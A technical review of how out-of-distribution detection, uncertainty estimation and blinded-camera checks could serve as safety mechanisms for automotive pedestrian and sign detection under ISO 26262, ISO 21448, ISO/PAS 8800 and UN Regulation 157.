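# Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation as safety mechanisms for automotive perception

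## Safety mechanisms for hardware and failures of learned perception

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and uncertainty estimation are methods for judging how far to trust a neural network's output while the network is running. OOD detection looks for inputs unlike the network's training data, and uncertainty estimation estimates how uncertain each output is. Assisted and automated cars use neural networks for perception, which means finding pedestrians, vehicles and signs in sensor data. Both methods matter for these cars because a perception network can fail even when everything in the car works as built.

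A perception network can miss a pedestrian while all the hardware works correctly, and hardware checks would not detect the failure. For example, suppose a car has one forward camera and a network that draws a box around each pedestrian in the image. On a wet evening, a person in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van. The lens is clean, the image sensor delivers a sharp frame, the memory holds the network's weights intact, and the processor carries out every instruction correctly. The network still draws no box around the person, so the emergency brake does not activate.

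Ordinary electronic diagnostics cannot detect this kind of perception failure, because they check whether the hardware works as specified, and here it does. Detecting the failure requires a monitor, a component that scores the network's input, internal state or output at runtime and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers would like to credit monitors as they credit hardware diagnostics, and the car industry has fairly exact rules for when a diagnostic qualifies for that credit.

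### How a hardware diagnostic earns credit

The rules for hardware safety mechanisms come from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits the scope to hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard uses "safety mechanism" to mean a technical function that detects or controls a failure so that the vehicle reaches or keeps a safe state. In one of the volume's examples, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state.

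The credit given to a hardware safety mechanism depends on a fault model, a failure rate, a detection method of known effectiveness and a fast enough reaction. The fault model lists the ways a part can break, such as a resistor failing open, a capacitor failing short or a memory bit flipping. The chip maker Infineon divides random hardware faults into permanent faults and transient ones, which a reset or a fresh write removes. Alpha particles and neutrons striking the silicon cause many of the transient faults. Analysts take a rate for each fault from historical component data, usually expressed in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation.

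Diagnostic coverage links the rate to the mechanism. It is the share of an element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control:

diagnostic coverage = detected failure rate ÷ total failure rate

The residual failure rate is the total failure rate multiplied by one minus the diagnostic coverage. A part with 100 failures per billion hours and 99% coverage has 1 undetected failure per billion hours. Engineers commonly grade coverage at 60%, 90% and 99%. *DC*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, gives these as the lower bounds of low, medium and high coverage under the machinery standard EN ISO 13849-1, and *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) assumes the same three values in a model of an automated car's electronics. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts undetected failures tenfold.

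*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) works through a real case, electric power steering. An overcurrent failure in the chip that controls the steering motor's supply circuit could steer the car without any command. The paper puts the failure rate at 28 FIT. A software check compares the motor current with plausible values and, if the current is far too high, opens a relay to cut the motor's power. Tables in ISO 26262 support 90% coverage for this type of check, which leaves 2.8 FIT uncovered. The other 25.2 FIT cause harm only if the safety mechanism has already failed, so the design also tests the relay every time the car starts. For the most demanding of the standard's four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL A to D), the target for the whole hazard is below 10 FIT. The check reduces the chip's contribution from almost three times that limit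 to just over a quarter of it.

The standard's single-point fault metric resembles diagnostic coverage and uses similar percentages, but it applies to all the safety-related hardware behind a safety goal, while diagnostic coverage describes one element. Ansys' *FMEDA and Diagnostic Coverage Metrics* lists the metric's targets as 90%, 97% and 99% for ASIL B, C and D. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a system's 99% target what coverage any one diagnostic needs.

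The system must react to a fault within the fault tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), citing the standard, defines as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments (2024), in the safety document for one of its microcontroller families, describes the sequence that has to fit within this interval: the mechanism detects the fault within a certain time, the system reacts, and the system enters the safe state. If the interval were 100 milliseconds and the relay needed 20 to open, the current check would have 80 milliseconds to detect the fault.

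These figures are less exact than their decimals suggest. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* criticises current practice for fixing the onset of the hazardous event by subjective judgement. The steering analysis takes its 90% from a table, and the same paper describes a fault tree as a record of the analyst's best understanding, not a proof. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) also warns that computers for automated driving are so much more powerful than conventional control units that many of the standard's detailed analysis techniques become very burdensome or even impossible. A perception monitor should be held to the standard that hardware diagnostics actually meet, which includes a fair amount of engineering judgement. For hardware, however, engineers apply that judgement to a known part with a known list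 of faults and a failure rate estimated from experience.

### A miss with no fault behind it

Nothing in the car malfunctioned when it missed the pedestrian, and the guideline volume of the same standard (ISO, 2018) explicitly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian emergency-braking system much like the one above, explains that a car can therefore meet functional safety requirements and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly.

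A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", a limit of specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that this includes both incomplete requirements and technical limits. For example, the specification is insufficient if it doesn't require the detector to find people pushing bicycles, and the performance is insufficient if the network finds too few of them despite that requirement. An insufficiency can have no effect for years. *STEAM &amp; MoSAFE* (2023) describes how a triggering condition activates it, a combination of circumstances in the scene that leads to a dangerously wrong output. For the person behind the van, the combination might be dusk, a wet road, a dark coat and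 a half-hidden body, none of which would cause the miss alone.

There is some evidence that this kind of failure is more common than broken parts. *The Safety Shell* (2023) cites an analysis of disengagements, when a human takes over from automated driving during a supervised test drive. The analysis attributed 14% of them to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies. Disengagements are not crashes, and test fleets run immature software, so these figures provide little evidence about the risk in a finished product. But improving hardware diagnostics alone would probably leave most causes of disengagement unaddressed.

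Three properties make the insufficiency hard to fit into the hardware scheme.

When a trained network misses a pedestrian, the failure is systematic. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same image, so a reset that clears a flipped bit does not correct the miss, and the next frame, with the same person in the same light, will probably produce the same miss. Duplicate hardware does not help either. Lockstep, a common processor diagnostic, runs the same program on two processors and compares their results in every cycle. Two healthy processors running the same network would both miss the pedestrian, so the comparison would detect no fault.

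How often a learned detector misses people depends on the mix of scenes it encounters, so a miss rate measured on a test set applies only to that mix. Suppose the network misses 2% of pedestrians in daylight and 20% on rainy nights (invented numbers). With the same network and the same chips, the overall miss rate is 2.9% in a region where rainy nights make up 5% of encounters and 9.2% where they make up 40%. By contrast, neutron strikes, which can cause random hardware faults, occur at a rate that hardly depends on the scene. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* states more generally that probabilistic methods suit random failures in electronics but not systematic ones.

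Nobody has a complete list of the ways a perception network can fail. An engineer can enumerate how a relay fails, but not every coat, posture, background and kind of light that might cause errors in a network.

ISO 26262 handles systematic software faults by requiring developers to find and remove them before release. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) shows how badly this suits a neural network. Under the standard's software requirements, every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, at all integrity levels, but a learned component typically has a test error above zero. For hardware, a very low error rate would be acceptable because nobody can eliminate random failures. Errors in learned perception are as systematic as software bugs but, in practice, as impossible to eliminate as random hardware faults. Some will therefore remain after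 testing, and the main reason for a monitor is to deal with them on the road.

Researchers already use the hardware term "safety mechanism" for runtime measures against perception errors. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) applies it to its own runtime remedy and lists missed objects and ghost objects (detections of things that are not there) among the errors to handle. Whether a monitor qualifies as a safety mechanism depends on what it can detect.

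### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain outputs

Most proposed monitors look for one of two warning signs, an unfamiliar input or an uncertain output.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the network's training data, and in-distribution otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, sorts the causes by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes, but the relation between an image x and its correct label y, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, if a network trained only on daytime images is used at night, the correct label for a person is still "person", but the image is unlike most of the training data. Fog, a blurred camera or a car exported from the United States to Britain can have the same effect. In a semantic shift, the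 labels change, either because a new class of object appears, such as a vehicle type that did not exist when the developers collected the data, or because the definition of an existing class changes.

Neural networks often remain confident on unfamiliar inputs, which makes those inputs harder to handle. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and then gave them images of random noise. With one network, a detector called ODIN, which computes its score from the network's class probabilities, rated the noise as more normal than a real test photograph in about 94 of 100 pairs. With another network, the same detector separated noise from photographs almost perfectly. The results show that an OOD detector can fail badly on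 an input that any person would reject at a glance, and that its performance depends on the network it monitors. However, the experiments used toy images and older networks, so they prove nothing about a production car.

Uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more or better training data could reduce it. For example, a detector trained on only three people on mobility scooters should be uncertain about a fourth, and three thousand more examples would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself. A figure eight pixels tall in the spray behind a lorry may be a person or a post, and more training data will not resolve the ambiguity, though a better camera or a closer view might. Epistemic uncertainty should rise on OOD inputs, so researchers often use estimates of it to detect them. However, a monitor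 has only an estimate of either kind, and that estimate usually comes from a network that can itself be wrong.

Hodge and colleagues use a picture of nested regions to relate these ideas to actual failures. The outermost region is the world, meaning everything a vehicle could meet. The operational design domain (ODD) lies inside it and covers the road, traffic, weather and other conditions in which the driving function is designed to work. The region the model has learned lies inside the ODD and is always an approximation, with gaps where the model is still wrong. An input can therefore cause trouble in three places: outside the ODD, inside the ODD but outside the learned region, and in the gaps within the learned region. The review illustrates these with traffic signs, and the last column applies them to the pedestrian detector.

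| Where the input lies | Traffic-sign example of Hodge and colleagues | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese sign in front of a car developed for Europe | A person in a blizzard, when the ODD ends at rain |
| Inside the ODD, outside the learned region | A rare sign with only a few training images | A person on crutches under a large umbrella |
| Inside the learned region, in a gap | A sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings | A person in a dark coat at dusk, a sight common in the training data |

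The middle row shows why monitoring the boundary of the ODD is not enough. The rain sensor, map and clock can all indicate that the car is within its ODD while the network receives input that was rare in its training data. The bottom row is a harder case for OOD detection. Hodge and colleagues describe it somewhat inconsistently. The caption of their diagram counts the gaps as OOD with respect to the model, while a later passage refers to in-distribution data that cause incorrect inferences. The later wording fits the example better, because an image of a person in a dark coat closely resembles thousands of training images. A detector that measures distance from the training data therefore has no basis for flagging the image, even though the network misses the person.

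Conversely, the network can perceive an unfamiliar input correctly. For example, it may draw a correct box around someone crossing the road in an inflatable dinosaur costume, even though the training data contain nothing like it. An alarm would correctly flag this input as unfamiliar but would not improve safety. Unfamiliar inputs and perception failures overlap, perhaps heavily, but the extent of the overlap can only be determined empirically.

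### What a monitor has to show

Henriksson and colleagues argue that the SOTIF process should lead to a safety requirement for a monitor that rejects outlying inputs, which they call a supervisor. But a monitor only counts as a safety mechanism in the sense that the steering relay does if it catches failures, catches them in time, keeps false alarms at a tolerable rate, and comes with evidence for all three.

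The nearest equivalent of diagnostic coverage is failure recall, the share of perception failures, such as missed pedestrians and badly misplaced vehicles, that the monitor flags. Hodge and colleagues rightly ask for measurable targets, such as a stated false positive rate at a stated detection rate, rather than "a robust OOD detector". But if the detection rate counts unusual inputs instead of perception failures, a monitor can meet the target and still miss every failure in the bottom row of the table.

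The fault tolerant time interval is hard to apply when a detector misses a person, because the interval starts with a fault and here there is none. A workable substitute starts when the detector should have reported the person and ends at the last moment when braking still avoids the collision. At 50 km/h the car travels almost 14 metres every second, so it covers about 7 metres if a monitor waits half a second for confirmation.

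False alarms are rare in the steering example because a healthy motor seldom draws an implausible current. A perception monitor raises a false alarm when it flags a frame on which perception was good enough for safe driving. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 1,080 false alarms an hour unless something filters them. If each one makes the car brake, the monitor itself becomes a hazard. Henriksson and colleagues found that catching 95% of the outliers from a collection of everyday photographs meant rejecting between 46% and 72% of the normal images, depending on the method and the network. Newer methods may do better on driving data, but they still face a trade-off between missed failures and false alarms.

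The evidence has to cover the monitor and the network together. If two temperature sensors drift in the same direction, comparing them won't reveal the fault. Similarly, a monitor that reads the network's internal features may fail on the same inputs as the network. An engineer can take the coverage figure for an electrical current check from a table in the standard, but the developer of a pedestrian monitor has to measure coverage on a sample of the network's failures. Supporting a claim of 99% recall with 95% confidence requires 299 independent cases in which the network missed a pedestrian and the monitor flagged every miss. Consecutive frames of the same person are not independent, so 299 of them count as roughly one case.

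## What ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 say about monitors

The standard that applies to a monitor depends on the kind of failure it detects. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to systems that contain AI. Developers can use a monitor under any of the three, but no publicly available ISO text quantifies how much risk a perception monitor removes.

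### Malfunctions, insufficiencies and AI

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware but not for software. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, explains that the standard sets failure-rate limits and coverage metrics for hardware, with stricter demands at higher integrity levels, while for software it prescribes methods such as coding guidelines, static analysis and fault injection. The steering check is software, but it counts toward hardware coverage because it detects a hardware failure with a known rate. A neural network's mistakes have no such rate, so detecting them does not count toward that coverage. In principle, a perception monitor could still count toward it by detecting a hardware fault, such as a failing image sensor that corrupts the picture.

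ISO 21448 starts from driving scenarios because there is no component failure rate to use. It divides them into four areas by whether the developer knows about a scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. The examples here apply the scheme to the pedestrian detector.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Pedestrians in daylight, whom the network finds reliably | Pedestrians in heavy spray, whom the network often misses in tests |
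| **Unknown** | A costume that nobody tested and that the network handles correctly | A mix of dusk, wet road and dark coat that nobody tested and that leads to a miss |

Development under ISO 21448 aims to shrink the areas of known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Testing turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, and the developer then improves the network, adds a sensor or narrows the ODD. Work stops when the developer can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Scholz and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 uses acceptance criteria for this, whereas ISO 26262 uses integrity levels.

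A monitor can help with both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. If the developer knows that heavy spray causes misses, the monitor can measure spray and restrict the driving function when it exceeds a limit. Developers can't write such a check for a danger they haven't foreseen. OOD detection is attractive mainly because it needs a sample of normal data rather than a list of dangers, but it works only if the dangerous scene also differs from normal data in a way the detector can measure. Engineers can also study recorded alarms to move scenarios from unknown to known.

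### What ISO has published about ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is titled *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is an ISO document that needs less consensus than an International Standard. ISO sells the full 172-page text, but the introduction and table of contents are free.

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system. For functional insufficiencies, it extends the concepts of ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and adds a causal model of where the insufficiencies come from. Developers use that model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk.

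According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, its guidance applies whenever developers can be expected to place safety requirements on AI that either performs the function itself or serves "as a safety mechanism". A pedestrian detector has the first role, and a learned OOD detector that monitors it has the second. The OOD detector is therefore within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, and its developer has to justify it with data, tests and arguments, as for the pedestrian detector. However, the phrase "as a safety mechanism" doesn't assign any coverage to the OOD detector or establish how effective it is.

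The introduction also explains why the document contains few hard limits. ISO considers the applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk. The document instead focuses on the principles behind a project-specific assurance argument, which is a structured case, supported by evidence, that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough. The scope statement on ISO's website adds that the document covers machine learning in general and not the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks. It is therefore unlikely to recommend a particular OOD score or threshold.

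The table of contents shows where the relevant guidance sits and roughly how long it is.

| Part | Title | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5.2 | Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty | 3 pages |
| 9.5.5 | Metrics, measurements and threshold design | 1 page |
| 10.5 | Examples of architectural and development measures for AI systems | 4 pages |
| 14.6.2 | Technical safety measures (during operation) | 1 page |
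| Annex G | Architectural and development measures for AI systems | 15 pages |

The clauses on metrics and thresholds and on technical measures in operation are each about one page long, so neither can cover individual monitors in much detail. In the title of 9.5.2, "uncertainty" may mean the uncertainty of a network's output, but safety engineers also use the word for doubt about whether their requirements and evidence are complete.

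Annex G is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. In ISO's draft of August 2024, four of the annex's subsections have titles related to monitoring: out-of-distribution data and its mitigation, confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification, monitoring multiple scores, and dynamic environment monitoring. The draft puts calibration, uncertainty quantification and the monitoring of multiple scores under "Training safety measures", and only dynamic environment monitoring under the heading for monitoring and system modification. This suggests that the drafters saw calibrated uncertainty mainly as a property to build into a network during development, but the placement of headings is weak evidence, and ISO changed some titles before publication.

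Two secondary accounts add some of the substance, though neither describes the contents of Annex G. Scholz and colleagues, who cite a committee draft, name OOD detection among the things that ISO/PAS 8800 adds to conventional verification and validation. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, restates many of the document's requirements. Several of them affect monitors:

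- Developers must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from errors of the AI components.
- They must support the effectiveness of the chosen combination of measures with an argument.
- They must identify safety requirements that support the measures used during operation.
- If the system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, they must report this to the team responsible for the larger system.

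The requirement that Hawkins restates refers to a combination of measures, so a developer argues for the whole set together, which might include better training data, a second sensor and a monitor. The current check in the steering example had its own coverage figure, but a monitor can contribute to this argument without one.

### The BSI traffic-sign example

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects traffic signs for an automated vehicle on British roads. He considers only functional insufficiencies and assumes that other analyses cover hardware failures and faults in the computing platform.

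The derivation begins at the level of the vehicle. A safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the vehicle can respond safely even if the network misses the sign in some of them. The system architect decides how many frames with a detection the vehicle needs, and works out from its maximum speed and its worst-case braking how early it needs them. Hawkins arrives at three requirements for the network:

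- It must detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where the planned path has no stop sign, it must report none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins gives no value for the permissible misses per 1,000 miles, so a reader can't check the step from there to 95% of frames. That step is difficult because a frame-level percentage doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated on particular signs. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, or 173 frames at 30 frames per second. If the network misses the sign in 5% of those frames, scattered along the approach, the car loses about nine frames and still stops. A network that detects 19 of 20 stop signs in every frame where they appear, and never detects the other one,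 also scores 95% if each sign appears in the same number of frames. This second network badly needs a monitor, unlike the first, because its car drives past one stop sign in twenty.

Hawkins then translates the three requirements into a single target for developers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit. The network must reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and sign obstruction or damage. Because one score stands for three requirements, a gain in one property can hide a loss in another. Hawkins says the developer has to show that the 0.90 limit satisfies all three.

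The example contains one component that resembles a monitor, a pre-processing step that evens out light levels, removes noise and resizes each image before it reaches the network. Hawkins writes that this step might also reject an image because of low light, high noise, camera damage or dead pixels, and that a rejection could trigger a safe-state mechanism in the larger system. He doesn't specify a threshold for rejection, the share of bad images the step must catch, or a limit on how many good images it may reject.

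It is also unclear whether a rejected frame counts towards the 95%. If it is excluded, a stricter filter can improve the network's score while giving the car fewer usable frames. If it counts as a miss, a few seconds of low sun could cause the network to fail the requirement for that sign even though it made no mistake. The filter responds to poor image quality, so a sharp, well-lit image of a sign the network can't recognise would pass every check Hawkins lists.

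In tests with simulated haze, the selected network keeps its mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins mentions that verification findings might lead the developer to renegotiate the requirements, for instance so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog. A car with that restriction needs a runtime monitor that measures fog on the road and reacts at a set threshold. The example covers requirements, data, design and verification, but doesn't work through the operation phase, when such a monitor would run.

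### An out-of-distribution detector in a motor controller

Scholz and colleagues combine ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 in one development lifecycle and propose monitoring at three levels during operation. At AI component level, OOD detection, plausibility checks and confidence estimates catch problems near their source. At system level, runtime monitors compare the AI's outputs with expected behaviour and can hand over to a backup controller or rule-based logic. At vehicle level, a separate unit checks whether the car is still inside its operational design domain and coordinates the switch to a safe mode.

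Their worked example is a neural network that replaces a position sensor by estimating the angle of an electric motor's rotor from current and voltage signals. They simulated how errors in the angle affect the motor's speed and chose a conservative error limit of 3 degrees. They then disturbed the network's inputs in several ways and recorded how often its estimates stayed within the limit. They used these results to define a good OOD detector as one that raises alarms under disturbances that push the error past 3 degrees and stays silent under those the network tolerates. This design is sensible because an alarm on an unusual input counts as correct only if the network's estimate was also wrong.

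Two of the four detectors tested, Mahalanobis distance and a diagonal version that needs less computation, measure how far an input lies from the centre of the training data. The other two, kernel density estimation and histogram scores, estimate how common similar inputs are in the training data. The table gives the approximate share of samples each detector flagged when the disturbance was strongest.

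| Disturbance | Desired response | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Many alarms | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Random noise | Many alarms | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Shift in time | Many alarms | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Wrong scaling | Few alarms | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |

No detector did well in every row. The histogram method caught the most offset errors but flagged 83% of the wrongly scaled samples. The diagonal method flagged the fewest wrongly scaled samples but missed nearly all of the offsets and time shifts. The scaling row is less certain than the others because the white paper groups scaling errors with the disturbances that the network tolerates in one passage and with those that degrade it in another.

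The percentages are also probably optimistic. Scholz and colleagues tuned the alarm threshold separately for each method and each disturbance, which isn't possible in a car because the disturbance isn't known in advance. They conclude that OOD detection alone may not be sufficient and recommend combining it with other checks on the system. That conclusion probably applies even more strongly to a camera, whose images contain millions of pixel values and vary far more than a few electrical signals. The figures in the table are shares of samples under one artificial disturbance, and nobody has estimated how often that disturbance occurs on the road, so they can't be read as diagnostic coverage.

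### Related standards and the revision of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report for all industries. Its chapter on control measures covers detection mechanisms for switching, supervision functions that keep an AI system's behaviour within safe limits, and redundancy and ensembles. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 says that many of these concepts also apply to road vehicles. TR 5469 warns that it is difficult to guarantee the performance of a function built with machine learning, which applies to a learned monitor as well as to the network it monitors.

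ISO/TS 5083 deals with automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, listed this annex beside Annex D.2 of ISO 21448, which discusses the implications of machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises the concepts of the two annexes. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 includes calculating collision rates as an example of how to validate a vehicle. A collision rate describes the whole vehicle, so it wouldn't show what a single monitor contributed. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, sets out safety principles for autonomous products, including those that use AI.

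ISO/PAS 8800 remains in force, but ISO is replacing it. ISO moved the document to stage 90.92, "to be revised", on 10 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. It then dropped plans for a two-part PAS, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), in favour of a full International Standard. It had entered a proposal for the second part of that standard on 3 March.

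On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* in its work programme. *Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can refine these requirements for machine learning. Registration is an early stage, so developers will probably have to work with ISO/PAS 8800:2024 for some time.

### An argument or a coverage figure

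These documents can be read in two ways. On one reading, a monitor is a SOTIF measure that reduces risk, and its developer has to argue for it case by case. ISO's introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 supports this reading, because it describes the treatment of functional insufficiencies as an extension of ISO 21448 and builds the document around project-specific arguments. The requirement to justify a combination of measures also supports it. For example, a developer might argue that a fog monitor, a radar and a lower speed limit together make the remaining risk acceptable for one car in one ODD. Another manufacturer using the same monitor would need its own argument, because its network would fail on different images.

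On the other reading, a monitor is a safety mechanism with numerical credit, much like the current check in the steering system. ISO does use the term "safety mechanism" for AI, and ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on metrics and thresholds and on the role of quantitative targets. Hawkins's example even provides a place where such credit could enter, the permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Suppose that the limit is one and the network alone misses five (invented numbers). A monitor that flags 80% of the misses, and whose alarm leads to a safe reaction every time, brings the total down to one:

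remaining misses = 5 × (1 − 0.80) = 1 per 1,000 miles

A chip's residual failure rate is calculated the same way, but here the developer can't take the 80% from a table. They would have to measure it on this network's misses, on the kinds of road where the car will drive, and again after retraining the network.

The two readings are partly compatible. A measured failure recall can serve as evidence in a case-by-case argument, and nothing in ISO's public text rules that out. But the second reading lacks a standard value that a developer could claim without measuring it. ISO's introduction, Hawkins, and Scholz and colleagues give no coverage figure for an OOD detector or an uncertainty estimate. The title of clause 9.5.5 doesn't rule out such a figure in the paid text, but ISO's view that detailed requirements are not possible makes one unlikely.

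A common method for measuring monitor performance may arrive before a standard value for it. The German standards body DIN says two technical reports have been in preparation since 2 June 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) could work through the operation phase, which Hawkins leaves out. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) is the more natural place to define monitor performance. Technical reports don't set requirements, so a developer would not automatically get credit for meeting a figure published in one.

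## Detecting blinded or degraded cameras

A check for a blinded or degraded camera is the perception monitor most like a hardware diagnostic. It targets known faults, such as mud on the lens, low sun, fog, airborne dust and poor focus. An engineer can reproduce most of them on a test track and count how often the check detects them. The filter in Hawkins's traffic-sign example was a check of this kind, though it had no threshold. A threshold is hard to choose because the check usually has only the image, and a clear image of a scene with little detail can look much like a degraded image of an ordinary scene.

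### Signs of a camera that cannot see

The simplest checks compute statistics of the image. Blur removes fine detail, so a common measure of sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian. The Laplacian at each pixel is the summed brightness of its four neighbours minus four times its own. It is near zero on smooth surfaces and far from zero at edges. If it varies little across the frame, the image is probably blurred, but an empty road under an overcast sky also has few edges, so a threshold strict enough to catch mild blur will also flag some sharp frames.

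To detect glare, the software can count the pixels that have reached the sensor's maximum value, but the count doesn't show where those pixels are. A low sun might saturate only 2% of the frame, and the car ahead might be in that 2%.

Motion helps detect a blocked lens. While the car drives, the scene moves across the image but a splash of mud stays on the same pixels, so a patch that hardly changes for several seconds is probably dirt. This method takes several seconds and doesn't work when the car is standing still. It is also much worse at detecting a thin film of water or dust, because the moving scene still shows through.

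Fog needs a different approach, because it takes away distance more than sharpness. Koschmieder's law describes how an object's contrast with its background fades in uniform fog:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance in metres, and β describes how strongly the fog scatters and absorbs light. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which a contrast of 100% has fallen to 5%, or about 3/β. If the software estimates β as 0.03 per metre from how the road surface fades, visibility is about 100 metres.

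That figure applies to a black object against a bright sky. A pedestrian in a dark coat against a wet road might start with a contrast of only 15%, which drops to 5% at about 37 metres. A monitor could therefore correctly report 100 metres of visibility when the camera would struggle to show this pedestrian at 40. The law also assumes that the fog is uniform. A dust cloud that begins 60 metres ahead breaks that assumption, and the road can look clear until the car is nearly in the cloud.

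A second sensor provides evidence that doesn't depend on the image. Radar passes through fog and dust far better than light does, so if the radar tracks a vehicle at 50 metres and the camera shows none, one of them is probably wrong. This check doesn't work on an empty road, where both sensors detect nothing whether or not the camera is blind. Radar also picks up echoes from bridges and guardrails, which would make a working camera look faulty. Comparing two forward cameras is less useful, since the sun can blind both at once.

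### Detectors trained on dirty lenses

Developers can train a network on labelled images of dirty lenses instead of writing rules for each kind of dirt. Researchers at the car supplier Valeo and their collaborators have done this for the fisheye cameras around a car's body, which sit low and get dirty quickly. In *TiledSoilingNet* (2020), Das and colleagues divide the image into tiles and train a network to estimate the share of each tile covered by each type of soiling. The output can trigger a lens-washing system. Because the estimates are per tile, the car can also keep using the clean parts of the image and give less weight to the dirty parts.

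The main difficulty is a shortage of training images, because lenses are usually clean. Uřičář and colleagues (2021), in *Let's Get Dirty*, trained a generative network to produce new dirt patterns along with masks marking where the dirt is, so the images needed no hand labelling. Adding these images to the training set improved the accuracy of soiling detection by 18%. The size of the gain suggests that the real images covered too few kinds of dirt, and the detector may still do badly on kinds that appear in neither the real nor the generated images.

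Accuracy is also a poor guide to safety. If mud covers 2% of the tiles, a detector that labels every tile clean is 98% accurate. An engineer would need separate figures for missed dirt and for false alarms on clean lenses. Even those would count dirty tiles rather than perception failures, and a patch of mud that is harmless over the sky can hide a child at a crossing.

### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, sets the approval requirements for automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, brake and accelerate on motorway-like roads, and the driver can do something else until the system asks them to take over. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

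The regulation treats detection range as a property that the manufacturer has to declare and a test has to confirm. For a system limited to 60 km/h, the forward range must be at least 46 metres. Paragraph 7.1.3 then deals with bad conditions. The system must have strategies to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that reduce its detection range, and the paragraph gives three examples:

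- preventing the driver from switching the system on;
- switching the system off and handing control back to the driver;
- slowing down when visibility is too low.

The manufacturer describes its strategies, and the technical service, the body that tests vehicles for the approval authority, assesses them. The regulation also requires self-checks that confirm the system's performance at all times. The example given is a check that the system has detected an object at or beyond the declared range at least once since the vehicle started. This check looks for evidence that the sensors are working, whereas most of the methods above look for signs of failure. However, detecting a lorry at 46 metres on leaving the depot is not evidence that the system can detect objects at that distance in fog an hour later.

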